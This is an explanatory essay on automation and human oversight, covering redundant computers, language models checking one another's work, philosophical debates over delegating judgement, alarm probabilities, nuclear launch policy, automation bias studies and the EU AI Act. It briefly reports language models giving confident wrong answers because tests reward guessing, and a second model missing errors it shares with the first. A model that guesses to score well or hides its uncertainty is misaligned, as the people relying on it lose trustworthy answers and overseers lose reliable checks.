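Redundancy also adds parts, and the connections between them can go wrong. NASA's space shuttle had four main computers that ran the same software in step. A fifth computer ran separate backup software. Chevers writes in *The Backup Flight System* that NASA had not originally planned to use the fifth computer to fly the shuttle. A review panel called the lack of a backup an unnecessary risk, partly because the scheme for keeping the four main computers synchronised was so complex.

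On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the space shuttle's planned first orbital flight, astronauts and technicians could not start the backup software. According to Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, it could not be started properly while the main software was running in the other four computers. The cause was a small synchronisation fault. NASA postponed the launch, and the shuttle took off on 12 April. In a later talk, *STS-1 Failure to Sync*, Garman said that engineers did not fully understand the problem until after the launch.

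A shuttle with one computer could not have had this fault, in which a precaution against synchronisation failure itself failed to synchronise. The fault did no harm because the shuttle was still on the ground, where it could safely wait. Engineers therefore have to count the faults that redundancy adds as well as the failures it prevents, though this doesn't show that NASA was wrong to want a backup.

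### AI models that check one another

Cost used to be a major objection to N-version programming, because three programs cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification.

Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to these versions too. It requires only that some inputs be harder than others, whether or not the programmers talk to each other or are even human. Programs from different models may vary more than programs from the same model. But models often learn from much of the same text and code, and if a misunderstanding about cosines is common there, more than one model may reproduce it.

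The same problem arises when one model checks another's work. Suppose a model makes a mistake in one answer out of 100. Testers plant mistakes in some sample answers, and a second model finds 95 per cent of them. If it also finds 95 per cent of the first model's own mistakes, one answer in 2,000 will contain an undetected mistake. But it may find fewer of those, because it tends to make the same mistakes itself. If it finds only 40 per cent, about one answer in 170 will contain an undetected mistake. Anyone who relies on the check therefore needs to know what share of the first model's own mistakes the second model finds. They can't infer this from the second model's high score on a general test, or from the fact that a different company built it.

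Voting among several models helps with mistakes that only a few of them make, but it makes a wrong answer more likely on a question that most of them get wrong, as with the input that 60 per cent of programmers mishandle.

When a formal proof is possible, a proof checker is a better check than a second language model because it isn't trained on the same text as the model whose proof it checks. However, a proof checker can't detect that something is missing from the specification, which a second language model might.

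## Whether judgement can be delegated to a computer

Redundant systems built to the same specification have the same omissions. When the designers did not anticipate a situation, someone has to notice, as officers at NORAD did in 1960, 1979 and 1980. If judgement is automated, a machine does this work and decides cases that its designers could not fully describe in advance.

People object to delegating such judgements to a computer on two grounds, which they often fail to distinguish. The first is that the computer would judge badly, and the second is that it should not make these judgements even if it would make them well. Good test results would answer the first objection but not the second.

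### Weizenbaum's moral objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became famous in the 1960s for ELIZA, a simple program that held typed conversations. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes his earlier article about a game-playing program, in which he measured the success of such programs by how many observers they fooled and for how long. But he was worried when some of ELIZA's users believed that it was intelligent.

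In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might even get some right, but they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes his conclusion that the limits on using computers can be stated only "in terms of oughts". Weizenbaum wrote that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, people ought not to give them tasks that demand wisdom.

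This last step returns to the question of competence. If the objection is that computers lack wisdom, it would no longer hold if someone supplied that wisdom, as might one day happen. Weizenbaum had a better argument in 1972, when he warned that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", so nobody would have a basis for challenging it. A defendant, by contrast, can ask a judge for reasons and appeal against them. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the University of Oxford, makes a similar point about harm. It argues that computers' decisions are different in nature, because a person harmed by a moral agent can say that the agent has wronged them. It does not argue that computers will make morally worse decisions.

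The argument from responsibility is strong for a prison sentence, because the court owes the defendant reasons. It has little force against an automatic reactor shutdown, because nobody expects a circuit to answer for what it does. For a nuclear launch, responsibility matters mostly before the decision, because a person who must answer for it has a reason to doubt the alarm, while having someone to blame after a mistaken launch would be no comfort.

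Weizenbaum also proposed two tests for applications. Scientists should reject any that would disgust a civilized person, and any that would clearly have irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. Downes thinks this part of the argument is weaker, and Weizenbaum's own example of the second test supports that view, because it was automatic speech recognition, which is now in most people's phones. The second test fits launch on warning much better than it fits speech recognition.

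### Moor's reply

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, replied in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that a computer's competence at a given kind of decision is an empirical matter. He first had to show that computers make decisions at all. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula and chose a move. By playing many games, some against itself, it learned which terms in the formula deserved more weight, and it eventually beat a champion. Moor thought that anything that weighs its options and picks one on that basis is making a decision. He didn't think using a formula ruled this out, since a person could use the same formula, only more slowly.

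How people should judge competence depends on the decision. If someone keeps picking the winning horse, it hardly matters whether they can explain how. But nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, so students and colleagues have to look at the reasons for them. Moor thought computers could also show competence through the reasons for their decisions. His example was MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections and could show them which rules had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

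Weizenbaum had written that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to human concerns. Moor answered that Weizenbaum was confusing a lack of information with a lack of competence. He argued that a doctor from abroad may know more about a patient's illness than anyone in the patient's own community, and that a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never catches one. He thought it at least conceivable that a computer would give outstanding reasons for a legal decision.

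*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes an argument against language models that resembles Weizenbaum's. It argues that a model's "judgment" is only a probability distribution over the next piece of text, and that the model can defend it only by producing more plausible text. By Moor's standard, this description of the mechanism doesn't settle how good the model's decisions are. But the point about defending a judgement weakens his method, because a language model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules it had used. For decisions like the professor's grades, a language model may therefore be harder to check than MYCIN, a much cruder program from the 1970s.

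Moor rejected three general rules for limiting computers. These would bar computers from making decisions that people want to make, that people make more competently, or that people cannot override. He challenged the third rule by imagining computers that drove cars with far fewer deaths, and an accident rate that soared whenever people took over. Waymo's injury record makes the safer computer driving in his example much less hypothetical, and Sizewell B already breaks the third rule by locking operators out for 30 minutes.

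Moor accepted only one limit, that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes an incident that shows what can happen when a computer chooses the means without information about the goal. During a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft in front and fired. The software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position, which was a good decision only as a way of hitting the target.

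Moor wrote that "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless someone had tested the computer rigorously, and he mentioned nuclear missiles as a case where deception about a computer's competence would matter greatly. His position therefore supports the weak claim about launch on warning. The standard there is as clear as in a horse race, since an attack is either under way or not, but there is no record of real attacks on which to test the computer.

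### Correct acts and reliable people

In his 1985 paper on the limits of proof, Smith also asked why people trust one another without proof. He noticed that people describe an act as correct but a person as reliable. A soldier leaves for war with a few general instructions, such as to obey the commander and help fellow soldiers. If the commander orders the murder of civilians, a court martial can punish the soldier for obeying. Instructions are always incomplete, and when they fail, armies rely on the soldier's judgement and sense of responsibility.

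Smith did not rule out building responsibility into a computer, but he thought the artificial intelligence of 1985 was as far from it "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon". He added that a responsible computer would still sometimes do the wrong thing, as responsible people do.

Smith's 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, turned this into a distinction between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is the calculation that computers excel at, including that done by systems that learn from data. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same subject, Smith defines judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. A system with judgement knows that its picture of the world is only a picture, cares whether the picture is right, and revises it when it conflicts with the world. Smith says present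 computers do not "give a damn", a phrase he took from the philosopher John Haugeland. Schrier's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* stresses that Smith does not rule out a genuinely intelligent machine in principle, so Smith's claim is weaker than Thompson's.

One of Smith's examples, quoted in drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), is a computer that copies a file to the USB stick in a certain slot. If someone swaps the stick just beforehand as a trick, the computer copies the file to the wrong one, because it cannot distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the stick its owner meant. NORAD's displays had a similar defect in November 1979, when they showed simulated missiles as real. The officers treated the display as a claim about the world and looked for other evidence.

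But an engineer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, or make a warning system check other sensors before it reports an attack. Smith would not call that judgement, yet it would have caught both mistakes. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, argues that Smith's standard is highly idealized. It may be the right standard for intelligence, but its implications for when people should use AI are less clear, and Smith does not say where tasks that need judgement end and those that need only reckoning begin. Hauser, reviewing Smith's book in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted more about people who lack judgement, since racism and sexism existed in people long before they appeared in algorithms.

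The fixed circuits at Sizewell B don't care about anything, yet the safety case required them to be more reliable than the computers. A machine therefore doesn't need judgement in Smith's sense to be reliable at a task that engineers can describe well. It needs something closer to judgement when the description may not fit the situation and no default action is safe. Even then, people need the behaviour that judgement produces, such as questioning an improbable alarm. Whether a machine can do this dependably without caring about the result is again an empirical question.

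### What an alarm is worth

How far to believe an alarm depends partly on facts that the sensor does not measure. Suppose that at any given check there is a one in 100,000 chance that an attack is under way. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. In 100 million checks there will be about 1,000 attacks, 990 of which set off the alarm. The other 99,999,000 checks will produce 99,999 false alarms. The probability that an alarm means an attack is therefore

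990/(990 + 99,999) = 0.0098, or about 1 per cent.

If real attacks are rare enough, most of a warning system's alarms will be false even if it gives only one false alarm in 1,000 checks. The signals from Thule in 1960 came with a figure of 99.9 per cent. If that figure described how rarely the radar was wrong when there was no attack, the chance of a real attack could still have been tiny.

Bayes' rule gives the same result more quickly. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely an alarm is during an attack than without one. This multiplier is 0.99/0.001, or 990, in every row of this table, and only the starting probability changes.

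| Chance of an attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

The staff who dealt with the Thule alarm had reasons to start near the top of the table, because Khrushchev was in New York and, as Smith mentions, international tension was not particularly high. The radar was also new. If a new system gives a false alarm once in 100 checks, the multiplier falls to 99, and a one in 100,000 chance of attack rises only to about 0.1 per cent.

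Even if the system caught every attack, an alarm would still mean only about a 1 per cent chance of one. A second sensor would help far more. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent, a second alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 again and raises the chance to about 91 per cent. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance drops to about one in 10,000. But two radars of the same design might both respond to the moon, and then the second alarm would add very little evidence.

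A computer can do this arithmetic faster and more accurately than an officer, but the numbers to put into it are hard to find. Without a record of nuclear attacks, the starting probability has to come from someone's judgement of the political situation. A crisis should raise that probability, but it may also produce more false alarms, because both sides are moving forces and testing equipment. The 50 per cent in the last row could therefore be much too high during a crisis, when people would be most inclined to believe it.

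The probability of an attack does not by itself determine whether to launch. Suppose a country's leaders think that launching by mistake would be 99 times as bad as failing to answer a real attack. They should then launch only if they are more than 99 per cent sure, and two agreeing sensors would not be enough. If they thought the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper and so makes clear human judgement more valuable in war. The figure of 99 is an example of such a judgement, which prediction cannot supply.

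The launch threshold also sets a priority among basic values, which Moor said computers should never choose. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that this limit is impossible because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. Any program that launches at some level of probability contains a threshold, such as 99 percent, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. In a program written as rules, people can find the threshold and argue about it. If a system has learned from examples when to launch, the threshold is implicit in its behaviour, and its owners may not know it.

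### Systems that learn

Thompson argued that a computer could judge reliably only if its designers had described every relevant circumstance in advance. Rule-based programs did suffer from gaps in these descriptions. Hauser mentions a kind of system that might recommend boiling an infected kidney, because boiling water cures the infection and the program has no rule about what boiling does to the patient.

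The designers of a learned system collect examples instead of writing such a description. The examples might be photographs that people have labelled "stop sign" or "ocelot", and a training procedure adjusts a very large number of internal values until the system's answers mostly match the labels. Smith accepts that this captures much more of the world's detail than rules did. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing will usually answer correctly when asked whether boiling water kills people or whether the moon reflects radar, although no programmer entered either fact, so Thompson's premise is false for such systems.

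The examples used to train a system don't determine what it should do in cases that differ from them. Suppose engineers train a warning system on simulated attacks and on radar recordings that happen not to include the moon. The rules "a large echo means an attack" and "a large echo moving at the speed of a missile means an attack" may both fit every example, but only the first would treat an echo from the moon as an attack. The data give no reason to prefer either rule, so which one the system learns will depend on details of its training that nobody chose for that purpose.

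This leaves engineers with much less of a specification to prove a system against. They can prove narrower facts about some learned systems, such as that slightly brightening a picture will not change the answer. They cannot prove that the system recognises attacks unless someone can define an attack in terms of radar signals, and they trained the system on examples because nobody could define one. Testing requires only labelled cases, though these must still resemble real use. With rules, a careful reader could at least have checked the specification for Thule and asked whether it accounted for the moon.

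Learning therefore weakens the strong claim, because a learned system may cope with more unforeseen situations than any list of rules, but it strengthens the weak claim, because people have poorer grounds for knowing which situations those are. How much this matters depends on the task. In 1985 Smith borrowed the term "systematic domains" for areas whose objects and relationships are fairly regular, such as bacterial infections, warehouse stocks and the flight paths of airliners. He contrasted them with conflict negotiations and anything else that depends on people's intentions. Past examples are a reasonable guide to next year's infections, which will mostly resemble last year's. They are less reliable for predicting an attack, since an enemy can study them and do something else.

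### How consistently AI models perform

Most published scores for AI models are averages, and an average can hide very different kinds of reliability. Suppose two systems each complete 90 per cent of a set of tasks. The first always succeeds on the same nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so its owner can find out which tasks it fails on and avoid using it for them. The second has a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt at any task, so no task is safe to give it. The chance that it succeeds ten times in a row on the same task is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

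Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 14 models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. Besides accuracy, they measured whether an agent got the same result on repeated runs, whether it coped with reworded instructions and faulty tools, whether its confidence matched its results, and how bad its mistakes were. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Newer models may be more reliable, but higher accuracy alone would not show that.

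A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90 per cent confidence. Calibration matters because the system can then refer cases it is likely to get wrong to a person. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. Although o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers, gpt-5-thinking-mini is a much better choice for any task in which a wrong answer is worse than no answer. OpenAI blamed wrong answers like these on tests that reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

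The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete by the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent chance of completing a software task that takes a person about an hour, and an 80 per cent chance of completing one that takes about 15 minutes. For a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimates in November 2025 were four hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The task length at 50 per cent had grown almost fivefold, while the length at 80 per cent had less than doubled.

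METR fits a curve in which each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. For Opus 4.5, going from even odds (50 per cent) to four to one (80 per cent) took about 3.4 halvings. Reaching 99 to one (99 per cent) from even odds would take about 11, which leaves tasks of roughly seven seconds. That figure extrapolates far beyond the data, and some recorded failures may be due to faulty tasks rather than the model. But it shows that a result at 50 per cent is poor evidence of performance at 99 per cent, let alone at the one failure in 1,000 that Sizewell B's safety case allowed.

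These models were built for general use, and a narrower system can do much better, as Waymo's cars have. The measurements are a reason not to infer from a model's impressive average performance that it is fit for a task in which one mistake is a disaster.

### What governments have said about nuclear launch

Governments have so far left the decision to launch nuclear weapons to people. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either statement. In December 2024 Congress stated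 in an annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

The American policy of 2022 covers more than the Lima statement. It includes actions that inform the president, so it applies to part of the warning system, whereas the Lima statement mentions only the decision itself. A president could keep that decision and still depend on a learned system for the estimate that an attack was 91 per cent likely, with a few minutes to accept or reject it.

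Leveson would go further than any of these governments. She credits the absence of nuclear accidents mostly to very conservative engineering, including simple mechanical devices that prevent accidental detonation. She wants AI kept out of nuclear command systems altogether because nobody can adequately assure how it will behave. Her position applies the weak claim as a rule for engineers. Unlike Weizenbaum's objection, hers would no longer apply if someone found a way to provide that assurance, though she does not expect this in the foreseeable future.

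In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it, and the Assembly's resolutions are not binding.

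## Whether a human supervisor makes the system safer

A promise to keep a human in the loop makes nuclear weapons safer only if the human will notice when the computer is wrong. Suppose a drug pump is about to give a patient ten times the usual dose. To prevent the overdose, the nurse needs time to act, the authority to stop the pump, enough skill to recognise that the dose is too high, and a source of information other than the pump, such as the doctor's written order. She also needs a reason to doubt the pump, because a nurse who has never known it to be wrong may not look at the order.

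The officers who cancelled the alerts of 1979 and 1980 had the authority, time and information to do so. The Lion Air pilots had the authority to override the 737 MAX's software but lacked the time and information. Automation tends to take away some of what people need to supervise it in the way Thompson wanted.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this gives people the hardest tasks while removing the practice they need for them. Most of her examples came from industrial plants that run continuous processes.

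An experienced operator can bring such a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects. These skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may control it like a beginner when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire the same skills.

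To take over, an operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. There is no time for this in an emergency. The designers of Sizewell B chose to make operators wait half an hour before they could override a shutdown.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators log the readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

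Bainbridge's most serious objection is that supervising a computer that makes better decisions than people is "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it can consider more factors than an operator can, and faster, the operator can't check a decision by repeating it. He can only decide whether the result looks acceptable, using the judgement that the company thought inadequate.

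A human supervisor can help when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as when a computer finds the factors of a large number and a person multiplies them together. A supervisor may also know something that the computer doesn't. Where neither is true, it is hard to see what the supervisor can contribute.

These problems get worse as automation improves, because operators intervene less often and so get less practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

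### When supervision adds more mistakes than it removes

Suppose a computer makes one mistake in 10,000 cases. Its supervisor catches half of these mistakes, but she also wrongly overrules the computer once in 5,000 cases. In 100,000 cases the computer makes ten mistakes, and she catches five but adds 20 of her own. That leaves 25 mistakes, two and a half times as many as the computer would have made alone.

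Let e be the computer's error rate, c the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and w the chance that she overrules a correct decision. The error rate of the pair is

e(1 − c) + w(1 − e).

When e is small, this is lower than e only if w is less than about c × e. In the example, c × e is one in 20,000, so the supervisor would make the system safer only if she were less than a quarter as likely to overrule the computer wrongly. The same supervisor would be very useful with a worse computer.

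| Computer's mistakes in 100,000 cases | Mistakes with the supervisor |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 520 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 1 | 20.5 |

This is one reason to leave some tasks entirely to machines. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, full automation is often the best solution for rigid tasks in which the system is unlikely to fail.

Some mistakes are worse than others, though. In the example the supervisor prevents five mistakes and makes 20 new ones, so she still reduces total harm if wrongly overruling the computer does less than a quarter of the damage of an uncaught mistake. This is why it is easier to justify giving reactor operators a button that shuts the reactor down than one that prevents a shutdown.

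The supervisor's two figures are hard to measure. A computer that is wrong once in 10,000 cases has to handle about a million to make 100 mistakes for her to catch or miss. Researchers avoid the wait by planting mistakes, usually far more often than a good system would make them.

### Missed events and wrong commands

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to report. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick looked for both kinds of error in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

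Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid might be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

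Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but on average the students who used it thought it announced only about 81 per cent. They relied on it despite trusting it less than it deserved, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors. Alberdi (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe such errors and lead to remedies, such as training, that don't address all the causes. A simpler cause may be that the joystick needed constant attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found that people monitor automation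 poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that students without the aid did better, but according to the figures in the NASA report, they did so only when the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and the others 83.68. An aid like this is a good choice if every event matters equally, but a bad one if the few events it misses are fatal.

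Aviation Today (2000) said the results should cause alarm about modern cockpits, but a study of students at a desktop computer is limited evidence for that. Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a related experiment with pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Those who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, although this may just be because careful pilots feel more responsible. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember signs that they had expected to see but that had not been there.

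### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Wrong automated advice can mislead doctors even though they consider one case at a time and don't have to stay alert for hours in front of a quiet display. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Even among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

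*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with good advice, the doctors given wrong advice must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

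The doctors could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group without advice. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the lack of correct advice rather than from trust in wrong advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by asking 46 doctors to answer each question alone first. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer, with citations to medical literature, and could change their own. The system was called CORA. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

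The citations did not always help. In cases where the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the misleading citations at random. The result is still worrying because people add citations so that users can check AI answers. Unlike the nurse's written order, a citation chosen by CORA is not an independent source of information.

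### People and AI deciding together

The doctors did much better with CORA than without it, but worse than if they had accepted all its answers, since the figures imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5 per cent of the same cases.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments on different tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

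When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations. One group of researchers showed this by using the same experimental design on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

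As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel review task. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an early randomised trial in which giving doctors access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

These results are a poor guide to rare disasters, because they measure average performance on tasks where mistakes are common. In addition, the person and the AI in many of the experiments worked from the same pictures or text, whereas a doctor on a ward can examine the patient and so has information the AI lacks. A supervisor with such information might greatly improve even a very good system.

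### Petrov and the Patriot crews

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

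Petrov could not launch missiles himself, so he did not personally decide against a nuclear war, though some retellings say he did. But his superiors would have had only minutes to act on his report. In later interviews, he said he doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to begin with far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He also said he had never been sure, and had thought the chances that the warning was real were about even.

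American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March, one battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both men in the aircraft. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and lacked communications equipment that would have given them more information about nearby aircraft. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them little about how to recognise a false alarm.

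Both Petrov and the Patriot crew had the authority to disbelieve the computer, and neither had much time. Petrov had a second set of sensors and good reasons for doubt, whereas the crew had very little of either. The crew also risked more by doubting the computer. If Petrov had been wrong, the radars would have shown it within minutes, but a real anti-radiation missile would have flown straight at the crew's own radar if they had held fire.

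Petrov's success is weak evidence that officers will reliably catch such errors. It is only one case, and the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles. The Patriot shootings are also only two cases. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that Patriot batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error could lead to such deaths. It recommended giving operators more control. That would help only if they also got better information and more practice at doubting the system.

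### The legal duty in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act exempts military systems, so it would not have covered the Patriot.

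Most high-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed this. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

Article 14 covers authority well and skill fairly well, but it does not expressly require that supervisors have enough time or a source of information independent of the AI. Its provision on automation bias has some experimental support. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the flight task alone or in pairs. Those who had learned about automation bias obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events. Telling students that they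 must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the on-screen instructions.

Adding a second person made no difference either. Yet Article 14 generally requires that when an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two people confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This rule may still work better than Skitka's experiment suggests, because the two people must check separately. Skitka's pairs shared a screen, and the second student also had multiplication problems to solve.

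Critics think such duties can shift blame without making anyone safer. For example, a company might give an employee 30 seconds to approve each decision of a recruitment program. If the employee approved nearly all of them and one turned out to be unlawful, the company could say that a person had approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The policy researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what oversight rules require, so the rules may make a bad system seem legitimate. He wanted organisations to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use it.

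The company in this example would probably break Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. But the article doesn't specify how many mistakes a supervisor has to catch, so a regulator may find it hard to prove that oversight is only nominal. Green's proposal would address this by making the company measure how effective its oversight is.

### Changing the task and the screen

The experiments with poor results mostly tested one arrangement, in which the machine gives a complete answer and a person accepts or rejects it, but designers can choose others. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. She thought it would be a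 mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

The best recent evidence for redesign comes from a randomised trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the trial in Pakistan, the doctors had trained to use AI and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average score from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

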